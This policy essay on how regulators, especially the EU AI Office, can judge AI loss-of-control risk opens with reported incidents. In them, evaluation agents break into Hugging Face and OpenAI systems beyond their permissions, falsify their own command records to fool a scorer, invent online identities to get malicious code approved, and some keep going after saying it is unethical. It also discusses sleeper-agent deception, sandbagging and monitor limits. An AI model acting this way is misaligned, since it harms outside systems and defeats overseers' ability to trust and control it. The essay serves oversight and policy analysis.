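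Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, then joined because it might help the group. One held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. No agent had been told to seek access to other people's computers, but access was useful for the score. This is a modest example of instrumental convergence, though not of power-seeking on the scale that Thorstad doubts.

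At least 20 per cent of the agents that METR studied also expressed an interest in falsifying their own records. About 7 per cent succeeded in small tests, making the record show one command while the computer ran another. In the cases that METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than a person, but a person who relied on the same records would also have been misled.

The attack ended less reassuringly than the word "contained" suggests. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. METR thinks some outside process killed them but does not know which. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster. An alert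 that day led staff to the activity, and on 20 July they connected it to the Hugging Face break-in and stopped the evaluation. OpenAI stopped all use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, which excluded the attack on OpenAI's own network, and could remove confidential passages. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The records were far too long for its three investigators to read, so they used this access to have GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. Hugging Face detected the break-in independently, so the basic facts don't depend on the model's analysis, but the agents' motives are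 less certain.

The attack made part of what Bengio and colleagues had written five months earlier out of date. They thought that the systems of early 2026 could not, over long periods, combine the abilities needed for loss of control. In July, agents found unknown security flaws, gathered login details, hid some of their actions and kept a joint project going for days. But the agents worked as a group, with many failures and quarrels, so the attack does not show that a single agent could do the same.

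### Anthropic and the British tests

Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, so carelessness at OpenAI cannot be the whole explanation. AISI, which has nothing to sell, reported similar behaviour. That made it harder to argue that the companies were showing off their products, which some commentators had suspected, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

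AISI's *Incident Report* is about a routine test of hacking ability that the institute ran with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI examined 122 runs with seven models and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Next Web reports that in the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a real person to approve it. The person rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

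About 8 per cent of the runs went out of bounds. Without the number of runs for each model, an official cannot tell how much worse Mythos 5 was than the others. AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. That is a better excuse for some exploration than for the false identities. It also makes the British case weaker evidence of disobedience than the American one, where agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw.

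### A warning or a security failure

One of the outside investigators agrees with OpenAI that the July attack was a warning shot, and writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get". On this view, the agents showed a tendency that will become more dangerous as they become more capable, and that they may learn to hide.

The other reading is that a company ran a dangerous experiment carelessly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI uses software to monitor chains of thought in many of its other projects, but was not running it on this evaluation. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Bengio and colleagues' Singapore Consensus likewise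 states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

OpenAI's claim about its monitoring deserves some caution because the company improved its monitors with hindsight, so their task was easier than detecting a new kind of misbehaviour would be. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the staff who received the 27 June alert let the evaluation continue.

The two readings are compatible, because poor security explains how the agents got out but not why hundreds of them attacked another company once they could. OpenAI attributes the attack partly to training, which had taught this model to be unusually persistent and had rewarded some elaborate cheating. It suspects that the agents' unauthorised messages came from training in legitimate teamwork.

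The readings lead to different predictions. If the problem is mainly security, break-ins should become rarer and less serious as companies isolate and monitor their tests, even as the models improve. The remaining incidents should occur mostly where someone left the protections off. If what happened in July was a warning, more capable models should get past the same protections more often, incidents should spread from laboratories to ordinary products, and agents should deceive people as well as test scorers. OpenAI could help settle which reading is right by repeating its new test on every model, with the same protections switched on, and publishing the rates.

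By the same logic, we can't interpret the scripts for secretly copying email, which OpenAI disclosed in November, without knowing which protections were running. The scripts support the warning if the new monitoring was on and missed them, but they support the view that better security works if the monitoring caught them before the agent could run them.

### Why a clean test reassures so little

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. By July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues regarded behaviour that undermines control as a major practical challenge for safety testing. They wanted tests that still work when a model conceals its misalignment or understates its abilities (sandbagging).

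The July agents, however, behaved worse because they knew they were in a test. They were trying to satisfy a scorer they had partly imagined. Evaluation awareness can therefore distort results in either direction, depending on what the model expects the test to reward.

A test that finds no problems also applies only to the setting in which it was run. Someone who had tested OpenAI's models with all of ChatGPT's protections on might have found almost nothing, and would have learned little about how the same models behave inside the company with those protections off. Officials therefore also need results from tests run inside the company without the protections.

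Rare behaviour is easy to miss as well. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 would do something dangerous. If a tester runs it 122 times, as many runs as AISI examined, the chance of seeing nothing is

0.999¹²² ≈ 0.89, or 89 per cent

A company that launched 20,000 such agents should still expect about 20 dangerous ones. Even if none of the 122 runs showed dangerous behaviour, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.4 per cent. One agent may be enough, since a single request for help started the board that drew in about 1,200 others. Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed how they behave in a large group.

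### Why an alarming test may prove little

Some experiments create the dangerous behavior they study. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to behave deceptively and then tried to train the deception away. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the deception survived and that the models sometimes became better at hiding it. This is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove deception, but not of how often models become deceptive without being trained to.

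Other experiments show that a behavior is possible but not that it is likely. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, testers asked it to pass one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out robots. It hired a person online to solve the puzzle, and when the person asked whether it was a robot, it said no and made up an excuse. One such exchange proves that a model can lie for a purpose, but measuring how often it would lie requires many exchanges, including some in which honesty would work just as well.

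The July evaluation was also unusual in combining an exceptionally persistent model, many impossible tasks and most protections turned off. An ordinary office assistant will rarely face all three at once. But each condition is fairly common by itself, because companies want persistent agents and users will unknowingly give them impossible tasks.

Incidents in ordinary use avoid the problem of contrived set-ups, because nobody designed a test to provoke them. In 2025, for example, a coding agent wiped a live database. It also created more than 4,000 false user records and wrongly claimed that the deletion could not be reversed. But such incidents do not show how often agents fail, because the public hears about the failures but not about the thousands of agents that work normally.

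### How far the evidence should move anyone

Suppose that an incident is twice as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Anyone who learns of it should double the odds they give to the catastrophe:

new odds = old odds × P(incident | catastrophe) / P(incident | no catastrophe)

In the 2023 project that brought believers and sceptics together, the median concerned participant ended at 20 per cent and the median sceptic at 0.12 per cent. The same incident would move them as follows:

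0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so 20 per cent becomes 33 per cent

0.0012 × 2 = 0.0024, so 0.12 per cent becomes 0.24 per cent

Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, yet the gap between their estimates has grown from about 20 to about 33 percentage points. The sceptic still thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, but an official should not conclude that the sceptic is ignoring the facts. It would take eight independent pieces of evidence of this strength to bring the sceptic above 20 per cent.

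The incidents at OpenAI and AISI both involved GPT-5.6 Sol and reduced safeguards. They are therefore not fully independent, and together they justify less than two doublings.

People will also disagree about the factor of two. A sceptic who blames the July attack on poor security might say that such an attack had a 60 per cent chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 50 per cent chance if it isn't. That would multiply the odds of catastrophe by only 1.2, raising the sceptic's estimate from 0.12 per cent to 0.14 per cent. A believer who accepts the 60 per cent but replaces the 50 with 20 would triple the odds, going from 20 per cent to 43 per cent. Asking advisers for both probabilities will reveal more than asking what they think of the attack. It is best to ask before the next incident, so that nobody can adjust the answer to fit what happened.

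The attack also did not meet all the conditions in one of the project's strongest cruxes, whether an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The July agents acquired resources, but people shut them down.

The same arithmetic shows how much evaluation awareness weakens a pass as evidence of safety. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a safe model would pass a test 95 per cent of the time. If a dangerous model would pass half the time, a pass lowers the probability of danger to about 12 per cent. If a dangerous model usually recognises the test and would pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 19 per cent.

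### Reading a test report

After the July attack, METR listed what an outside investigation of such an incident should find out. The Decoder reports that its questions include which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether the developer's remedy addresses the cause. An official can put similar questions to any test report:

1. Does the result concern what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what its surroundings let it do?
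2. Which version of the model did the testers use, and which safeguards were on? Will people use it in the same way?
3. What did the instructions allow and forbid, and was the task possible?
4. How many runs were there, and how many went wrong? How many agents will run in real use, and can they communicate?
5. Could the model tell that it was in a test, and did the testers check whether they would have noticed cheating or concealment?
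6. Who chose the data and paid for the work, and who could remove passages from the report?
7. If something went wrong, did the testers find out why, and have they repeated the test after the repair?
8. Would the model have gone further if it had been able to?

The published evidence does not show whether the July agents would have done something much worse for a better score, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

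### Indicators and warning levels

A checklist helps with one report at a time. To follow the risk over years, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method that American intelligence services developed in the Cold War to give warning of missile launches and troop movements. An indicator is a behaviour to watch for, and an indication is a documented case of it. They propose seven indicators, which fit the July attack unevenly:

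| Indicator | What to watch for | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covert pursuit of a goal behind an appearance of obedience | Agents planned to make cheating look legitimate |
| Manipulation | Exploiting people, or working with other AI systems to get round human control | Agents worked together against the restrictions, but rejected a plan to email a dataset's owner |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs in people | Mostly aimed at the scorer |
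| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown or correction, or hiding errors | Mixed: agents hid cheating, but some risked their own runs to help others |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or computing power without approval | Clear |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing an unintended goal learned in training | Plausible, given what the training had rewarded |
| Model and behaviour drift | Alignment that gets worse over time | Rule-breaking rose during training, though the indicator mainly concerns systems in use |

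By February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had found indications of all seven in experiments, academic research or ordinary use. Evidence that such cases are becoming more frequent, more harmful or harder to stop would therefore be a stronger warning than one more example of deception.

Their warning levels, numbered 0 to 5, are meant to capture this. At Level 1, the behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point to the same indicator, and Level 3 covers repeated incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures don't work.

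The July attack is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it combined several indicators, involved concealment and damaged another company, which are features of Level 4. Officials who adopt the levels should decide beforehand how to class a test that harms outsiders. Otherwise, a ministry and a developer could place the same event near opposite ends of the scale.

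## What regulators can judge themselves and what they must borrow

A regulator who has never trained an AI model can find out whether a developer tested its model before release, who approved the results, and whether the developer reported an incident on time. These are ordinary inspection questions. Judging whether the tests would have caught a dangerous agent is much harder, and very few people in government can do it.

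The European Commission has to judge some matters itself and borrow others' judgment on the rest. Signatories to its Code of Practice must assess several risks, including loss of control, and on 2 August 2026 its AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

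### Checking the process and checking the answer

| What the developer should do | What a regulator's own staff can check | What takes specialist knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk of loss of control | Whether an assessment exists, predates the release and covers this risk | Whether it considers the right scenarios |
| Test the model | Which version the company tested, how often and with which safeguards | Whether the tests would reveal a dangerous ability, or a model that recognises them |
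| Report incidents | Whether reports came on time and agree with what victims and staff say | Whether the company would notice an incident at all |
| Let outsiders evaluate the model | How long they had, what they could see and what the company did with their advice | Whether they looked in the right places |
| Put someone in charge of the risk | Whether that person has staff, money and access to senior management | Whether that person's decisions are sound |

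Inspectors can do useful work through ordinary checks, without knowing machine learning theory. For example, if a company tested one version of a model in March and released another in May, they can ask for new tests. But even well-kept records can contain wrong answers, and they can't include what the company missed. In July, Hugging Face announced a break-in by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so even honest staff at OpenAI could not have reported it promptly.

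Developers also choose many of the standards by which officials judge them. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without telling developers how to choose.

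Suppose two developers report that their agent never tried to escape, but one did 200 test runs and the other did 20,000. The first result is compatible with a true escape rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, and the second with a rate of up to about 0.015 per cent. If both had to publish the number of runs, any official could see the difference, but a specialist would still have to judge whether the runs were realistic.

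### Pay, speed and computing power

Counts of the people who supervise the most capable models for the EU differ slightly. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit at 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, puts it at 37. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes 38 people as an addition to the office, but that number is so close to the others that it may refer to the same unit.

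All of these are far below what critics want. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports an estimate that the work will probably take more than 150 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 for the safety and compliance units, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which also compares the office with Britain's AISI:

| | EU AI Office | AISI |
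|---|---|---|
| Staff in the second half of 2025 | More than 125 | About 250, of whom about 90 were technical |
| Initial funding | €46.5 million | £100 million |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities, for many technical roles |
| Pay | Rigid scales | Can exceed normal civil-service pay |

The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, which has well over 100 responsibilities, while the British institute enforces no law and its staff can concentrate on research. But the differences in pay and nationality rules matter. The AI Office advertised jobs at between $55,000 and $120,000, with very little tax, when technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. Hiring took months, and some applicants accepted other jobs while they waited. At least two of the office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025.

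The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who had worked on telecoms policy and roaming charges. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. That need not be a problem if he learns to question specialists well, but his unit needs specialists for him to question. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission took more than a year and a half to announce that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports.

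Legal procedure is slower than the systems it covers. OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator access at Hugging Face. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) gives a developer at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. The delay protects companies from arbitrary decisions, and the Commission can order interim measures first in urgent cases where there is initial evidence of a breach. But recognising the urgency takes expertise that the office may not have at the time.

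Serious testing also needs a lot of computing power. METR's investigation of the July attack used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. A regulator that relied on such gifts would need the goodwill of a company it might have to fine. The Commission is therefore building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### What the Commission can demand

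Secrecy is the limit that a law can do most about. Until August 2026, developers could decide how much to show European officials. Since then the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models. The implementing act, which entered into force on 10 August, lists what access may include:

- the model itself, through the same kind of connection that customers' software uses or from inside the company
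- the source code and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while officials are using it

Officials can ask for every level of access that the developer's own staff have, or more. This should stop a company from offering inspectors a safer public version while its staff use a more dangerous one, provided the inspectors know the other version exists. Officials can also make the developer switch off any logs of their work, which is sensible because a developer that saw the tests could train its next model to pass them.

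Regulators may need an insider for that. Help Net Security describes a tool that lets engineers, contractors and compliance staff report a developer and answer follow-up questions anonymously. The separate complaints tool for the public is much less useful here because it is not anonymous and does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers.

### What the Commission bought

In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for technical help with AI safety, worth €9.08 million in total according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. One concerns loss of control. Four cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks, and the last covers software and cloud infrastructure for testing agents.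 The contractors on each of the five risk lots are to:

- hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds
- develop new tests that only the Commission can use, and adapt existing public ones
- write a standard procedure and reporting template for risk assessments
- carry out complex evaluations on request, such as attempts to make a model misbehave
- brief officials regularly on new models, incidents and safeguards

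The Irish Times reports that the Commission awarded contracts late in 2025 to specialists including METR, EquiStamp (an American company that stress-tests AI) and Epoch AI (a non-profit that tracks AI developments). According to the procurement records, a loss of control "may result in large-scale safety or security threats".

A threshold is the point at which officials start to treat a model as dangerous, so the contractor that proposes it under the tender has a large say in whether the Commission finds that the risk exists. Officials take part in the workshops and can reject a proposal, but they will struggle to do so if nobody on their side can explain why another threshold would be better.

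The budget is also modest. An average lot is worth about €1.5 million, and the model access METR received for free for a single investigation would have cost more than a fifth of that.

### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, which must be wrong, since Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported them on 26 August.

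Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. The other concerned safety and security, and Virkkunen has reportedly confirmed that some of the most advanced developers received questions. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, these developers had to explain how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' safety advice, and how they monitor a model after release.

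Ordinary officials can judge many of the answers, so asking questions was a good way for a small office to begin. A company that ignored its own evaluators' warnings will look bad to any reader. But the office will have to test models itself to find out whether those evaluators were right.

On 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that he also said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, a possibility it had not previously raised in public in connection with specific incidents. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. The Commission's known steps so far have been questions, warnings and preparations.

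Some campaigners wanted the Commission to move faster. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, thought the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that she wanted officials to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. The Commission could easily defend an early fine for missing paperwork in court, but an early recall because a model might escape control would be far harder to defend, since its experts would have to persuade judges that the danger was real.

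### Other sources of expertise

In-house scientists are the most useful because everything else depends on them. They can tell whether a contractor's report is sound, and their employer has no product to sell. However, few governments can afford to hire enough of them, and a scientist who spends three years reading company documents may fall behind the field. Some will also hope to work for the companies later.

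**A scientific panel** gives a regulator access to experts it could not employ. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* says that the Commission appointed 60 independent experts for two years to advise on matters such as systemic risks and evaluation methods. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and the Commission can then investigate. This makes it harder for officials to ignore a danger for political reasons. But panel members can only report risks they know about, and the companies hold much of the relevant evidence. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* gives the date of that meeting as 23 November. A panel that meets so rarely is better suited to reviewing methods than to handling an emergency,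 although the Commission can appoint individual members to evaluate a model.

Contractors are quicker to hire than civil servants and bring tools that already work. But they take much of the knowledge with them when the contract ends, unless officials learn to use the tools. The Commission was wise to ask for written procedures and private tests. Developers can't train models to pass tests that are kept private, though outside researchers can't check those tests for mistakes either.

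**Mandatory auditors** would spare the regulator most of the cost because the companies would pay them, but being paid by the companies they judge is also their main weakness. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, and the auditor approved accounts that hid enormous debts. A government can reduce this problem by choosing the auditor itself, paying it from a levy on developers, and forbidding other business between auditor and developer. Even then, AI auditors would have no equivalent of the accounting rules that financial auditors apply, because there is no agreed test for whether a model would escape control.

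**Evaluators inside companies** can see unreleased models and incidents that never reach the press. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit them, and Hungary has proposed that the EU place its own safety teams in the leading companies, according to Martino Lena. METR's evaluators learned enough in six days at OpenAI to correct the first account of why the agents attacked. But OpenAI chose the period they could investigate, which shows the danger of letting a company set the terms of access. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may also come to share their assumptions. Fixed-length appointments would help, and so would a legal right to stay after writing a critical report.

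**International panels** are cheap, and many governments take them seriously. The British government agreed to pay £720,000 for an organisation to recruit experts and deliver the *International AI Safety Report*, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025). That is a little more than half the value of an average lot in the Commission's tender. A small country could save much work by starting from such a report. But the report can't settle whether that country should allow a particular model next month, and the 2026 edition was already partly out of date by July.

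### Who judges under American rules

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September is voluntary. According to Forbes' *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

| Rule | Main duties | Who judges whether the risk exists |
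|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, document the work and report serious incidents | The developer first; the Commission can run its own evaluation and overrule it |
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise risk assessments and report critical incidents | The developer; the state mostly checks publication, reporting and honesty |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours | The developer, though a new state office will assess large developers |
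| White House accord | Have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The developer and its auditor |

In every case, the developer inevitably makes the first judgement, because nobody else knows the model so early. The regimes differ in what happens if an official disagrees. In the EU, the Commission can demand the model, test it and, if necessary, restrict its sale. Under SB 53, a developer that publishes a foolish risk assessment and follows it may well have complied with the law, although journalists and rival researchers can criticise what it publishes. The accord gives officials no legal means of making a developer even publish an assessment or follow it.

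One advantage of California's approach is that a state with few specialists can punish a company for lying or concealing an incident without first proving that AI takeover is possible. But the absence of penalties does not mean that the state has examined the models and found them safe.

### How borrowing goes wrong

Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise, can happen without bribes. The American aviation regulator had long let Boeing employees do much of the certification of Boeing's aircraft because they knew the designs best. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional investigation found that some of these employees had known of safety concerns and failed to pass them on. AI regulators could repeat this mistake if they let developers' staff define the tests, run them and interpret the results.

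Weak legal powers make capture more likely. If a developer can withdraw access whenever it likes, as Anthropic reportedly did when it withheld its latest model from AISI, a public evaluator has a reason to avoid offending it. The Commission can require access, which removes much of that pressure.

A second danger is dependence on a small community in which the same organisations advise governments, work with developers and campaign for regulation. METR has worked with both leading developers and the Commission. EquiStamp also works on the CBRN lot, as a subcontractor to a group that includes SaferAI and SecureBio, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio (2026) had already won a contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the US and the EU partly rely on the same people. SaferAI, which the Commission pays for advice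 on risk, joined other organisations in publicly urging it to use its new powers.

The overlap extends to the commentary that officials read. An article in Transformer quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute on the AI Office's need for more staff, and discloses that the institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher. Uuk also writes the institute's newsletter on the AI Act. An official who reads the article, the newsletter and the institute's 2023 call for a pause may think that three independent sources agree, when all three are linked to the institute.

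The advice may still be right. People who know how to test for loss of control usually came to the subject because it worried them, and they learned much of what they know by working on developers' models. The implementing act deals sensibly with these conflicts of interest. Before appointing an expert to evaluate a model, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with that developer or another one in at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare interests, and the developer can object.

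The act requires the Commission to weigh such ties but does not automatically exclude anyone who has them. A strict ban would leave it with very few experienced evaluators. If the Commission wanted METR to evaluate an OpenAI model in early 2027, it would have to consider METR's agreement with OpenAI for the August 2026 investigation. It might reasonably decide that METR's experience outweighed the loss of independence, but it should publish its reasons. The rule also mainly covers ties to companies, so it would not reveal whether every candidate shared the same view of AI takeover.

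The third danger is mistaking good procedure for safety. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how developers should divide the work of managing systemic risk. They must assign people to oversee the risk, own it, support and monitor the work, and provide assurance that the work is effective. They must also give these people money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The report turns the division of responsibilities into a detailed checklist based partly on other safety-critical industries.

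These are good rules, and an inspector without a technical background can use them. But OpenAI's staff investigated the alert of 27 June before they let the evaluation continue, so an inspector might have marked every rule on monitoring and response as met. The staff were wrong to think the agents were harmless, and no checklist could have revealed that unless someone asked for their reasons.

### Remedies, and whether to judge at all

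More money would help most with hiring. The EU could exempt a few dozen technical posts from its usual pay scales and nationality rules, as Britain has done to some extent. It will never match the AI companies' salaries, but it only needs enough specialists to tell when a contractor or developer is wrong.

A regulator can also make borrowed advice easier to check by paying a second team to argue against the first, with at least one adviser who doubts that AI takeover is plausible. On the loss-of-control lot, the second team might ask whether systems that pose no serious danger would cross a proposed threshold. Another team could look for ways a dangerous model could stay below it. This kind of check need not be expensive. AISI has bought an outside review of its own methods for about £64,000, according to Find Tender's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*.

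Some of the scarce expertise should go to other risks. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted by Dagens PS, warns the Commission against devoting all its enforcement resources to cybersecurity and loss of control because of the headlines. The safety unit has fewer than 50 people, so time its specialists spend studying takeover is unavailable for other work. An office can reduce this conflict by starting with work that serves several purposes, such as testing whether a company would detect an agent stealing data, which is useful whether the agent is following a criminal's instructions or acting on its own.

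A more radical answer is that general regulators should not judge the question at all. An office that handles copyright summaries, chatbot labels and fines has little chance of resolving a dispute that divides Turing Award winners. It may also look for whatever answer suits its existing powers. On this view, a specialist institute should assess the risk, elected politicians should decide how much of it to accept, and the regulator should enforce the resulting rules.

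In EU food safety, the European Food Safety Authority assesses whether a substance is dangerous, and the Commission and member states decide what to do about it. This separation makes it harder for ministers to disguise a political choice as a scientific finding. A similar institute for AI could bring specialists together and keep them out of daily enforcement.

The food authority can draw on toxicology, but an AI institute would have no comparable science of takeover. It would recruit from the same small community as the AI Office and need the same access to companies, so separating the two would not make its judgement much more reliable. The regulator would still have to decide whether a finding justified taking a model off the market. It could leave others to estimate the probability of takeover, but it would need someone on its staff who could read the institute's report and notice if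 the conclusion did not follow.

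## Deciding while experts disagree

A regulator can decide whether to require a safety measure without first settling whether AI will escape human control. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) describes a similar decision about skating on a frozen lake. A skater who doesn't know whether the ice will hold considers how likely it is to break, how much she would enjoy an afternoon's skating, and how miserable a soaking would be. The regulator likewise has to weigh the chance of losing control, the harm it would do, and what each measure would cost and achieve.

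People who disagree about the risk can still agree on what to do. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* calls the argument that AI will destroy the world vague, but supports regulation because rogue agents and criminals could do serious damage. The entertainment-news site TheWrap considers the dispute over extinction less relevant than the lack of oversight.

### Probability and acceptable risk

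Experts can advise an official on how probable a loss of control is, but they have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable. Even if everyone agreed that the chance of AI takeover was 1 per cent, Beth Barnes of METR would consider that too high a risk to take to get AI's benefits sooner, while a patient with an incurable disease might accept it for a faster cure. Neither would be making a scientific mistake, and elected politicians should choose between them because they answer to the people who would bear the risk.

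*Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on a popular podcast and concludes that they differ mainly about causes and predictions, not morals. Officials should therefore not assume that sceptics care less about human survival. But even if both sides agreed on the probability, someone would still have to decide whether to accept the risk.

In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski warns that risk regulation can make policy decisions look technical. For example, a report that calls a model "acceptably safe" combines an estimate of the danger with a judgement that people should accept it, so an official should ask for only the estimate.

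### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that values also affect how much evidence a scientist should demand. No hypothesis is completely verified, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wonders how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not wanted to be surer.

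The philosopher Heather Douglas builds on this argument in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. She argues that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but must never replace evidence. An official may therefore act on weaker evidence because an AI takeover would be terrible, but may not treat its being terrible as a reason to think it likely.

Henschen's *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk* explains that Rudner's argument starts from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Jeffrey denies this and thinks scientists should only assign probabilities, because how serious a mistake is depends on what people do with the answer. The same test results might justify giving a batch of polio vaccine to monkeys but not to children. The statement "this vaccine contains no active virus" does not mention either use, so a scientist cannot say how serious it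 would be to accept it wrongly.

Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 per cent, and so must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that having a degree of belief is not the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. But Rudner is right that value judgements can enter before anyone calculates a probability. For example, someone testing an AI agent has to decide whether a strange login was an attempted escape or harmless exploration, and a tester who worries more about missing a danger will count more attempts.

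Philosophers still dispute whether this argument defeats the ideal of value-free science, a debate Dressel discusses in *Inductive risk*. Officials don't need to wait for philosophers to resolve it. They can ask advisers for probabilities and a list of the borderline cases behind them, then set a separate standard of evidence for each possible measure.

Let A be the cost of a measure that turns out to be needless and B the net harm of failing to take it when the danger is real. If the measure would prevent the harm, it is worth taking when the probability of danger is greater than

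A / (A + B)

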